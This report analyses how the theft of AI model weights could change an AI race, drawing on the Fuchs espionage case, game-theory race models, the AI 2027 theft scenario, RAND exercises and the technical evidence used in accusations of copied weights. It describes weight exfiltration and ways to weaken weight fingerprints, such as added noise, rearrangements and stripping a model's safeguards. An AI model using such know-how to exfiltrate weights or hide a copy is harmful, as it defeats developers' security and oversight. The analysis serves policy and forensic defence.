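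Theodore Hall, a young Harvard physicist, also spied for the Soviets at Los Alamos. The codebreakers found a 1944 telegram describing his recruitment. He did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and the government never prosecuted him. Benson and Warner think this was probably because prosecutors could not have made a case without revealing the codebreaking.

Moscow had found out about the codebreaking anyway. William Weisband, a Russian speaker who joined the codebreakers' Russian section in 1945, was almost certainly a Soviet agent. Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union, began receiving the translations when he took a post in Washington in autumn 1949. By late September he had learned that investigators believed the agent known as CHARLES, another cover name for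 REST, was Fuchs. According to several accounts, Moscow began in October to warn agents who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee.

The Americans began to discover the leak in April 1950, when a former Soviet agent identified Weisband as his handler. They suspended Weisband but never charged him with espionage. He received a year in prison for contempt of court after he skipped a grand jury hearing.

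Secrecy protected less than American officials had thought, because the Soviets already knew that the Americans were reading their telegrams. In the model by Axelrod and Iliev described earlier, the loss from using a source depends on how much that use shortens the source's life. But the Soviets could not take back telegrams they had already sent. By 1947, when Weisband could have told Moscow about the codebreaking, the codebreakers already had nearly all the messages they would ever be able to read. Publishing the translations could still have alerted unidentified spies or led Moscow to tighten its other codes. American officials also didn't know until 1950 that the secret was out.

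Benson and Warner consider the continued secrecy around Venona "not illogical", given the Korean War and the fear of a larger conflict. They also describe the harm it did at home. People who thought the government was sheltering spies did not know how many it had found, while others suspected that innocent people were being scapegoated. Senator Joseph McCarthy exploited the confusion. The CIA did not receive its first Venona translations until 1953, so until then officials estimating Soviet capabilities worked without some of the best evidence of what the Soviets had stolen.

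### Two orders for a hydrogen bomb

The theft could have influenced one of the largest decisions of the arms race, because Fuchs confessed four days before Truman publicly backed work on the hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light ones, and physicists expected it to be about a thousand times more powerful.

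American scientists began studying the hydrogen bomb in 1942, and the physicist Edward Teller led theoretical work on it at Los Alamos from the autumn of 1943. The work had low priority during the war. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's wartime director, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, supported further research as government advisers from 1947 until September 1949. Galison and Bernstein found that the weapon became a major issue among scientists only after the Soviet test, when some advisers proposed a crash programme.

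Responses to the test differed. Oppenheimer and Conant now opposed the hydrogen bomb, even if the Soviets built one. The commission's advisory committee of scientists met on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed developing it. The physicist Enrico Fermi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build it if the Soviets did.

By the time Fuchs confessed, supporters in Congress had already pressed Truman for an early decision. In a letter published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commission warned him that members of the congressional atomic energy committee had returned from its laboratories enthusiastic for an immediate programme "at highest priority". Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners, had also written to Truman on 25 November to urge the same thing.

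Truman's first order on the hydrogen bomb was more cautious than people often remember. In a letter to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission on 31 January 1950, he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible (summarised in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 2023). In public he said he had directed the commission to "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). On the same day he ordered a review of national strategy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. He asked for it in light of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability", and did not mention espionage.

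It is hard to tell whether the Fuchs case affected the January order, and Hirsch and Mathews (1990) leave the question open in *The H-Bomb*. Some of the president's advisers may have heard about the case, because the FBI had suspected Fuchs since September. Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that anyone ever told Truman about Venona, but he could have learned about Fuchs from the British investigation. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was still learning about the case on 3 February, when he recorded as news that Fuchs had returned to the United States in 1947 and attended meetings at the commission (Truman Library, 1950).

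They are much more confident about March, when Truman ordered an all-out hydrogen bomb programme. They think the revelations about Fuchs "definitely influenced" that decision, and Teller also thought Fuchs had played an important part. Fuchs had attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, so officials had to assume that Moscow knew what the Americans had known then. In February Brigadier General Herbert Loper, a Pentagon adviser on atomic weapons, estimated that in the worst case the Soviets might already be producing a hydrogen bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then asked for the all-out effort.

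The theft mattered largely because it made officials think the Soviets might be further ahead. The Soviet atomic test had already made the hydrogen bomb, until then a minor research project, a matter for national decision and persuaded Truman to back it. Fuchs's confession seems to have made him move faster. After March most staff at Los Alamos worked six days a week, and in May the Atomic Energy Commission decided to build two reactors to make tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb was expected to need. The Korean War added to the pressure when it began in June, so later spending is poor evidence for the influence of the test or the confession.

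The Soviet case offers only a narrow lesson for AI. A nuclear test proved that the Soviets had a working bomb, however they got it. A rival running stolen weights has no comparable need to hold a test, and might hide what the model can do. Officials could then have good evidence of a theft but little evidence of capability, the reverse of their position in September 1949.

### Whether the stolen hydrogen bomb plans worked

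The officials who feared what Fuchs knew about the hydrogen bomb had not checked whether it was right. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett calculated that the 1946 design would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. The reactor time to make one kilogram of tritium could instead produce about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen atomic bombs. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the fuel ignited, the reaction would probably die out before it spread.

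Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos during the war, wrote in a secret 1952 history that "every important point" of the 1946 hydrogen bomb programme had been wrong. Teller and Ulam found a workable approach only in early 1951, nearly five years after Fuchs left Los Alamos. Bethe argued that the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort if they had followed Fuchs's information.

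He also said that the Americans could have done their calculations before Truman's decision, because the data were already available. The United States still had everything Fuchs had seen, just as a developer whose weights have been copied still has the original model. By testing the old design first, officials could have judged how far a Soviet programme based on it was likely to get. Testing would not have ruled out a better Soviet idea, but it would have shown that the theft alone did not put Moscow close to a hydrogen bomb.

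Russian records have since made Bethe's conclusion look too sweeping. The Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov reported in 1996 that Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence further material in March 1948, including a scheme for using radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. The scheme resembled part of the later successful design. The stolen plans helped persuade the Soviet government to expand its own hydrogen bomb research that year, although they did not contain a workable design.

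Hirsch and Mathews suggest that the Americans gave away the more important secret themselves. Skilled scientists could have worked out from the debris of the first full American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, that the fuel had been strongly compressed. Bethe thought the Soviets had probably learned about the compression this way. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that his colleagues collected snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain.

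## How news of a theft would change an AI race: models, experiments and exercises

Klaus Fuchs's confession seems to have sped up American work on the hydrogen bomb because officials feared that their lead had shrunk. News of stolen AI weights would raise the same fear. Whether that fear was justified would depend on how far ahead the victim was before the theft and how long the thief could keep up.

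### How large a lead there is to lose

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American models. On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a wider gap in hacking, with open-weight models six to seven months behind.

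These figures compare models that anyone can use. A thief who took one of the stronger models that developers keep for themselves could gain more than three months.

The advantage would also fade as both sides built newer models. Suppose a theft lets a rival that was three months behind catch up, but the rival then improves at half the leader's speed because it has fewer chips. After six months it is three months behind again. If the stolen model speeds up the rival's own research, so that it improves at three-quarters of the leader's speed, the gap takes a year to reopen. Proof of the theft that arrived after that would still matter to the people guarding the next model, but it would be a poor reason to change the pace of the race.

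### What rivals do when they learn they are close

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of two states competing to develop a dangerous technology. Each state starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety effort from 0 to 1. Safety effort slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety effort. The winner then uses the technology. If the winner's safety effort was 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that hits both states.

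Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and a disaster is worth 0. If its rival wins safely, the state gets 1 minus a number called enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, the state gets 0.1, so losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

Research involves luck, so the state with the better performance doesn't always win. Its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is low, luck can easily overturn a small lead. When m is high, a small lead nearly always wins.

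Decisiveness also determines how careful the states are. Extra safety effort makes a victory more valuable but less likely. If the states are equally capable and both know it, these effects balance in the model when each state's safety effort is 2 / (m × enmity), up to the maximum of 1. The table shows the results.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 wins | Risk of disaster between equal rivals (enmity 0.9) |
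|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 63% |
| 20 | 98% | 89% |

When two rival states are equal, neither cuts corners at m = 2 because doing so would improve its chances too little, but at m = 20 the gain is large enough that both do.

Learning a rival's true capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover they are nearly level may both cut back on safety. If they discover they are far apart, the leader can be careful without losing its lead, and the trailing state has less reason to take risks in a race it will probably lose.

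Emery-Xu and colleagues compared a race in which everyone knows both states' capabilities with one in which each state knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous when m was above about 6. Below that, secrecy was more dangerous, because a weak state that doesn't know how capable its rival is may cut corners in a race it would otherwise have given up.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) had reached the gloomier conclusion that public knowledge made the race more dangerous when enmity was high. But it assumed the most decisive race possible, in which the state with the better performance always wins.

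The effect of a theft is easy to calculate in that extreme case. The leader is as careful as it can be without letting the rival overtake it, so its safety effort equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that enmity is 0.9 and a theft cuts the leader's lead from 0.45 to 0.09.

| Situation | Leader's safety effort | Winner | Risk of disaster |
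|---|---|---|---|
| No theft, and both sides know it | 0.50 | Leader | 50% |
| A theft the leader doesn't know about | 0.50 | Thief | 59% |
| A theft both sides know about | 0.10 | Leader | 90% |
| No theft, but the leader assumes one | 0.10 | Leader | 90% |

If the leader doesn't know about the theft, the thief can put almost 0.41 into safety and still finish slightly ahead. If the leader finds out, it wins the race, but only by giving up most of its safety work. Knowing raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.04 to 0.10, but everyone else then faces a much higher risk of disaster.

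The last row shows that assuming theft can do a kind of harm that doesn't arise with software repairs. In this example, a government that rushes its AI development because it wrongly assumes a theft needlessly raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 90%. Good evidence that no theft had happened would be worth a lot to that government.

The danger is much smaller in a less decisive race, but it is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, as most new AI models do. So far, though, several companies have stayed within months of each other without any of them winning outright. That could change if AI speeds up its own development enough to turn a small lead into a large one.

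A theft might also create a danger that the example leaves out. In another version of the model, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, and both states take less care because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. Two countries running copies of the same AI system could be in that position.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also offer historical cases, which are looser evidence. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that they were slightly behind in space, and President Eisenhower sped up their satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases suggest that beliefs about a rival affect the pace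 of a programme, but they provide little evidence about whether the hurry made accidents more likely.

### An experiment with a tempting shortcut

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, and each chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

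A player who won or tied risked a setback. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They had also expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices, and it did not.

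They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it, with nearly twice the odds in the fullest versions of the analysis. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant at the usual threshold, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the combined estimates imply that a lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

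Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10%. At 60%, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But the simulation matched the participants most closely when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it explains only part of what they did.

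The experiment did not test what happens when somebody learns of a theft. Players could see each other's moves throughout, and a risk endangered only the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides. Still, officials who confirmed a theft would learn that their rival had made an aggressive move and that their own lead had shrunk. If they behaved like the participants, the aggressive move alone would tempt them to respond in kind.

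### When level rivals slow down together

People in the experiment also copied caution, so rivals might be able to slow down together. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace development so that safety research could catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

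In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies would do this out of self-interest. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Once the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

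Suppose two companies' profits grow by 20% a year if both race at full speed, and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research, which advances half as fast. If being ahead of safety research carries a constant risk of disaster, both companies are better off slowing down once that risk exceeds 10% a year, the growth they give up. Each may still race if it expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh found that companies always race when the risk is low and that racing cannot be stable when it is high. At intermediate risk, companies may or may not keep racing, depending on what each expects of the other. A company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances a certain distance beyond safety research and then waits. When the companies are level and not too far beyond safety research, both pause.

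A theft would immediately bring the follower level with the leader. When the risk of disaster is high, it might therefore make both sides willing to stop sooner. When the risk is in the intermediate range, a theft could delay this if the victim took it as a sign that the rival did not intend to stop. Fudenberg and Koh designed the model for companies, but they think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

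They also found that slowing down together is harder when companies can hide new capabilities. The longer a cheating company can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. A thief secretly running a stolen model could build a lead in the same way. Reliable detection could therefore support an agreement even if nobody ever stole anything, because each side would expect to catch the other cheating.

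Information looks more helpful here than in the calculation above, where confirming a theft raised the risk of disaster. The results differ because the states in that calculation choose their safety effort once and cannot respond to each other. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can resume racing as soon as they see a rival pull ahead, so each has something to lose by cheating.

### The theft of Agent-2

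In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) imagined a theft and its aftermath in detail. They wrote the scenario after about 25 tabletop exercises, with comments from more than 100 people. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival called DeepCent. By early 2027 OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed of the company's research into better algorithms.

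In February 2027 Chinese agents use an insider's access to copy Agent-2 from about 25 servers in under two hours, taking roughly 4% of the weights from each. An older AI model that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the unusual traffic, and the company tells the White House. The signs of a state operation are unmistakable, so the Americans know almost at once what was stolen and who took it.

The table lists the American measures over the next six months. The August measures were a response to both the theft and the rapid progress of OpenBrain's newer models.

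| American measure | What it achieves in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team | By May officials consider the weights secure, but research secrets still leak |
| Cyberattacks on DeepCent | No serious immediate damage, because China has cut key computers off from outside networks |
| Military forces move around Taiwan | China does the same, and tensions rise |
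| Staff need security clearances | Some employees lose their jobs or access, but one spy remains |
| Officials wiretap employees in August | They catch the last spy |
| Tighter chip controls in August | China's lag is more likely to grow than to shrink |
| Plans to pool American computing power or bomb Chinese data centres | Officials keep them in reserve |

Diplomats also consider an arms control treaty. China, which fears losing the race, approaches the United States without success, because American officials would rather extend their lead.

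The theft helps DeepCent, but not enough to catch up. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, but the shorter gap represents more progress because AI has sped up research. In early 2026 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, so a six-month lead is worth about nine months of ordinary progress. By the summer of 2027 they improve 10 to 25 times as fast, so a two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months. Officials who learned only that the thief was two months behind could badly underestimate the gap.

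The scenario is a forecast in the form of a story, so its outcomes are its authors' judgements. They later pushed back their estimate of when such capable models would arrive. They also chose to have the theft discovered quickly, which removes most of the problem of confirming it. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, reports that ten participants in a security workshop put the chance that the American government would learn of such a theft within a month at 46.9%. Dean, who also worked on the scenario, raised this estimate somewhat because he expected the government to be watching AI companies more closely by 2027.

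The same group doubted that the company's defences would be fully repaired after a theft was discovered. They saw a 32.8% chance that the government would urgently raise security to RAND's highest level within six months of learning that China had stolen a model with strong hacking abilities. Dean assumed it would take about a year. These are the guesses of only ten people, but they are a reason not to assume that proof of a theft would lead to action.

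### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

Unlike the officials in *AI 2027*, participants in exercises at RAND did not agree fairly quickly about what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the president at a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. According to Girven, the game is one of a series that also includes a scenario named Cyber Surprise.

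They began with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company wanted government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

The game involved no theft, but the participants faced a similar problem. They had to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to have a framework for working with the companies and its own experts who could assess such claims quickly.

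Many recommended measures to help American developers, such as investment, looser energy regulations and access to sensitive or classified data. They disagreed about how far to go against China. Those most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hold China back. Those more worried about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

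The split depended on what people thought AGI would do for the country that built it first. Participants who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures and making a crisis with China more likely. Confirming that China had a stolen model would not settle the disagreement over whether to race or negotiate.

### The threat of sabotage

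*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the fear of sabotage could keep an AI race in check. A country that seemed close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate the others should expect them to attack the project before it succeeded. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the computers that train the model, then bomb data centres if necessary. Knowing this, each country would hold back. The paper calls this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

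Under this theory, a confirmed theft would not by itself justify an attack, because the trigger is a bid for dominance and a rival that has copied the leader's model has at best caught up. The case for sabotage would be stronger if the rival was using the copy to speed up its own research and might soon overtake everyone. To establish that, officials would need evidence of how the rival was using the model.

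The theory also applies to the victim. A country that can steal its rival's best model has less reason to fear being left behind. If the victim then makes its next model impossible to steal, the other country may see sabotage as the only way left to keep up.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that nobody could miss, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so the attacker must judge from incomplete intelligence how close the rival is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) similarly objected that states that can't reliably observe each other's progress may overlook a real breakthrough or attack because of an imaginary one.

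Sabotage might not work either. Dean forecast that American cyberattacks would slow China's AI research by only 3% in April 2027, shortly after the fictional theft. He expected the effect to reach 10% in August and 40% in December, by which time American AI would be far better at hacking. Participants in his January 2025 poll thought that if China's AI could handle hacking tasks that take an expert team one day, America's would have to handle tasks that take about 23 days to gain an extra month's lead within three months.

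An attack on a data centre wouldn't get the weights back, because the thief could keep copies elsewhere and load them onto other machines. Sabotage would have to damage the thief's ability to run the model, so officials would need to know where it was running and how easily the thief could replace the hardware.

### Whether to make the theft public

A government or developer that confirms a theft has to decide whom to tell. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a similar choice, in which a laboratory with proof that its AI has a dangerous ability can issue a public warning. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it also gives a competitor reason to think the laboratory may have made a breakthrough.

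Advanced laboratories lose the most when a competitor speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. The competitor knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of a breakthrough than it would if every laboratory had to report its findings.

For example, suppose 60% of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and a competitor will speed up only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that it faces an advanced one. When the competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. If a warning benefits the laboratory by 1.4, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. If the government doubles the benefit to 2.8 by paying a reward, the number of warnings doubles and the competitor speeds up after every one, so it speeds up four times as often overall.

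Ding found that a confidential way of reporting dangers can greatly reduce how often a public warning makes a competitor speed up. He also found that warnings reduce the risk of an accident on balance when preventing one is the laboratory's only reason to speak, because such a laboratory keeps quiet whenever it expects the competitor's reaction to do more harm than the warning would prevent. Rewards for reporting can remove that safeguard by giving the laboratory another reason to speak.

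Public evidence for the effect is limited. Ding cites Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI expanded its security programme shortly afterwards, but it had started the programme in February, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the announcement affected its plans. In a clearer case, OpenAI said it had begun work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

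News of a theft could have similar effects. Software companies would learn that they needed to prepare, and other AI developers would learn that a foreign intelligence service had thought the model worth stealing. The thief would learn that the victim knew, and might hurry to use the copy, as in the earlier example where knowledge had negative value. A government could avoid some of this if, before saying anything in public, it briefed the companies that most need to act.

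### Which responses need proof

The next model needs better protection whether or not anyone has stolen the last one. Proof of a theft might persuade a company to accept the cost, although Dean's poll suggests it may not.

The investment and energy measures that RAND's participants discussed would speed up development without requiring developers to skip safety tests, and a government could justify them on suspicion of a theft or for ordinary economic reasons. Skipping tests is riskier, and officials should demand much better evidence before encouraging it. They would need to know that a theft had happened, that it had closed most of the gap, and that a small lead would decide the outcome. An intelligence service could establish the theft and perhaps measure the gap, but it could not settle whether a small lead matters, because that is a judgement about the technology.

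A developer that wants to slow down instead needs evidence that its rival does not have the model, though such evidence is hard to get. If the developer is three months ahead, it can spend up to three months on extra safety work before the rival catches up. An undetected theft would eliminate that lead without the developer knowing.

Governments can open negotiations on suspicion alone, because talking risks little and doesn't punish anyone. Keeping an agreement to pause is harder, because each side would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training a new model or using a stolen one for research. Proof of one past theft would not let them check this. It might make an agreement less likely by destroying trust, although it could also help by convincing the leader that it has little lead left to protect.

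Sabotage requires the strongest evidence. Before ordering it, officials would need to be confident about who had the copy, where it was running and what the rival was doing with it. They would also need to believe that an attack would delay the rival by more than the few per cent Dean expected in the spring of 2027, and that the delay would be worth the risk of retaliation. In *AI 2027*, the Americans know within hours who took Agent-2, but their cyberattacks still fail.

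## Accusations of copied weights and the evidence for them

Any action against a suspected thief depends on showing that the rival's model is a copy. So far, public disputes over copying have mainly involved models with published weights, since anyone can download both models and repeat the tests. In most of these disputes, the accusers said that a company had built on a competitor's freely available model and passed the result off as its own, not that it had stolen the weights.

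### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion weights. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had made it by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B and training it further.

The group's evidence came from attention, the part of a model that works out which earlier words matter to the current one. Each layer has four large tables of weights for this purpose. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the numbers in each table were spread. They plotted the spread from the first layer to the last, which gave four curves for each model, and calculated the correlation between different models' curves. A correlation of 1 means that two curves rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

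Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of twelve models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group also checked a model that Alibaba had openly made by enlarging one of its own, using the same method Huawei had allegedly used. The enlarged model's curves still resembled those of the original.

These results made the accusation plausible, but Yoon and colleagues gave no cutoff for a match and no false-positive rate. Different Qwen models scored up to 0.9 against one another, so similar training methods might explain much of a high score. Each curve also has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so two curves that merely drift in the same direction can correlate strongly.

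Huawei replied that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code, according to a news article by Zhang (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that Huawei said it had followed the rules for using other companies' open-source code. That is a reasonable answer to the copyright notice, because a company can reuse the code that runs a model without reusing the model's weights.

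According to The Decoder, the analysis later disappeared from GitHub, where HonestAGI had posted it. The dispute remains unsettled. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, later reported that the test used in the analysis caught 99.2% of related models in a standard collection while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. But that result depends on a cutoff chosen for that collection, and it doesn't show which side of the cutoff Pangu falls on. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin".

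### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The South Korean company Upstage was competing in a government programme that required each team to train its own model from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyun, the head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He had compared the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the numbers passing through each layer, and found them 96.8% similar in places.

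Ko had used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so they score high on this measure whether or not the models are related. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even though one rises while the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives their correlation, which is −1.

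Upstage responded the next day by holding a public meeting, streamed live on YouTube, where it opened the model's full training records. Its chief executive compared the accusation to noticing that two English dictionaries have similar contents. On 3 January Ko apologised and said he had gone public before checking further, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

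Ko's company, Sionic AI, then published a new analysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*. The table shows its results for the most similar layer in each pair. Phi is an unrelated Microsoft model, while another company openly built INTELLECT-3 from GLM.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
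| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the corrected measure, Solar Open was no closer to GLM than Phi was. Sionic AI cautioned that LayerNorm weights alone could not prove or disprove copying, since the ones it compared made up about 0.0002% of the model. The training records were therefore better evidence for Upstage than the new statistics.

Upstage also had to explain a licence notice. Digital Today reported that the company said it had used open-source code to make the model easier to run and had corrected the wording to credit the source.

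### Two confirmed copies

In January 2024, someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted an unidentified model online. Users noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral and scored close to GPT-4 on one test. Some guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a Mistral model compressed to run on cheaper hardware.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of a customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. A watermark is a pattern that a developer deliberately plants in a model, and it can help trace a leak if each customer's copy has a different one.

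In the other case, from June 2024, Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that two Stanford undergraduates had admitted failing to credit Chinese researchers for their model Llama3-V. Part of the evidence was a test of whether Llama3-V could read rare inscriptions on ancient Chinese oracle bones. The Chinese researchers had trained their own model to do this, which few developers would do.

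The outside clues suggested the correct conclusion in both cases, but only someone with inside knowledge could settle the question, as with Solar Open.

### Fingerprints in weights

Comparing weights can produce much stronger evidence than Ko had. The channels that carry information through a model have no natural order, and shuffling them in the same way throughout the model would not change its answers. Their order depends on the random numbers that training starts from, so two models that start from different numbers end up with different orders, even if they learn the same things. A copy largely keeps the original's order through further training, because changing it would not improve the model.

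Zhang and Goldstein's test, MDIR, looks for this arrangement in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. It finds the rotation that best lines up one model's table with the other's, then the reordering of channels closest to that rotation. The match score, c, is close to the number of channels, n, for a near-perfect copy. Unrelated models score much lower, but not zero, because some reordering will always line up a little by chance. The probability p that unrelated models would score this well by chance is roughly at most

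log p = log(n!) − c²/2.

The term n! is the number of possible orders of the channels, and it corrects for the test having picked the best order. For a small model with 896 channels, a score below about 102 could easily arise by chance.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a Qwen model of that size. They discarded its token table, switched it to a different set of tokens and retrained it. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the score was 94.5, too low to count as a match. It was 180 after 3.3 billion tokens and 326 after 12 billion. A score of 326 puts the probability of a chance match at about 1 in 10 to the power of 20,806. The channels in the retrained table returned to their old arrangement because the rest of the model still used it.

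They also trained four small models from two sets of random starting numbers and two sets of data. Only models with the same starting numbers matched. A match in the weights is therefore good evidence that two developers did not just use the same data.

Adding random noise to the weights doesn't hide a copy either. When the noise was as large as the weights, Zhang and Goldstein's test still found a near-perfect match, and by then the model's score on a multiple-choice exam had fallen from 50% to 27%, barely better than guessing. Other changes might hide a copy better. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some mathematical rearrangements could escape their test, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that long further training and heavy pruning can weaken fingerprints in weights.

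A thief would probably remove a model's safeguards, and doing so weakens some fingerprints. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns that make models refuse harmful requests. Removing the safeguards lowered a model's similarity to the original to about 0.5, but unrelated models scored near zero.

Even a perfect match under MDIR doesn't show which model was derived from the other, or whether both were derived from the same public model. Mistral had built the leaked model on Meta's Llama 2, so a match between it and another company's model might only mean that both companies had started with Llama 2.

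### Fingerprints in answers

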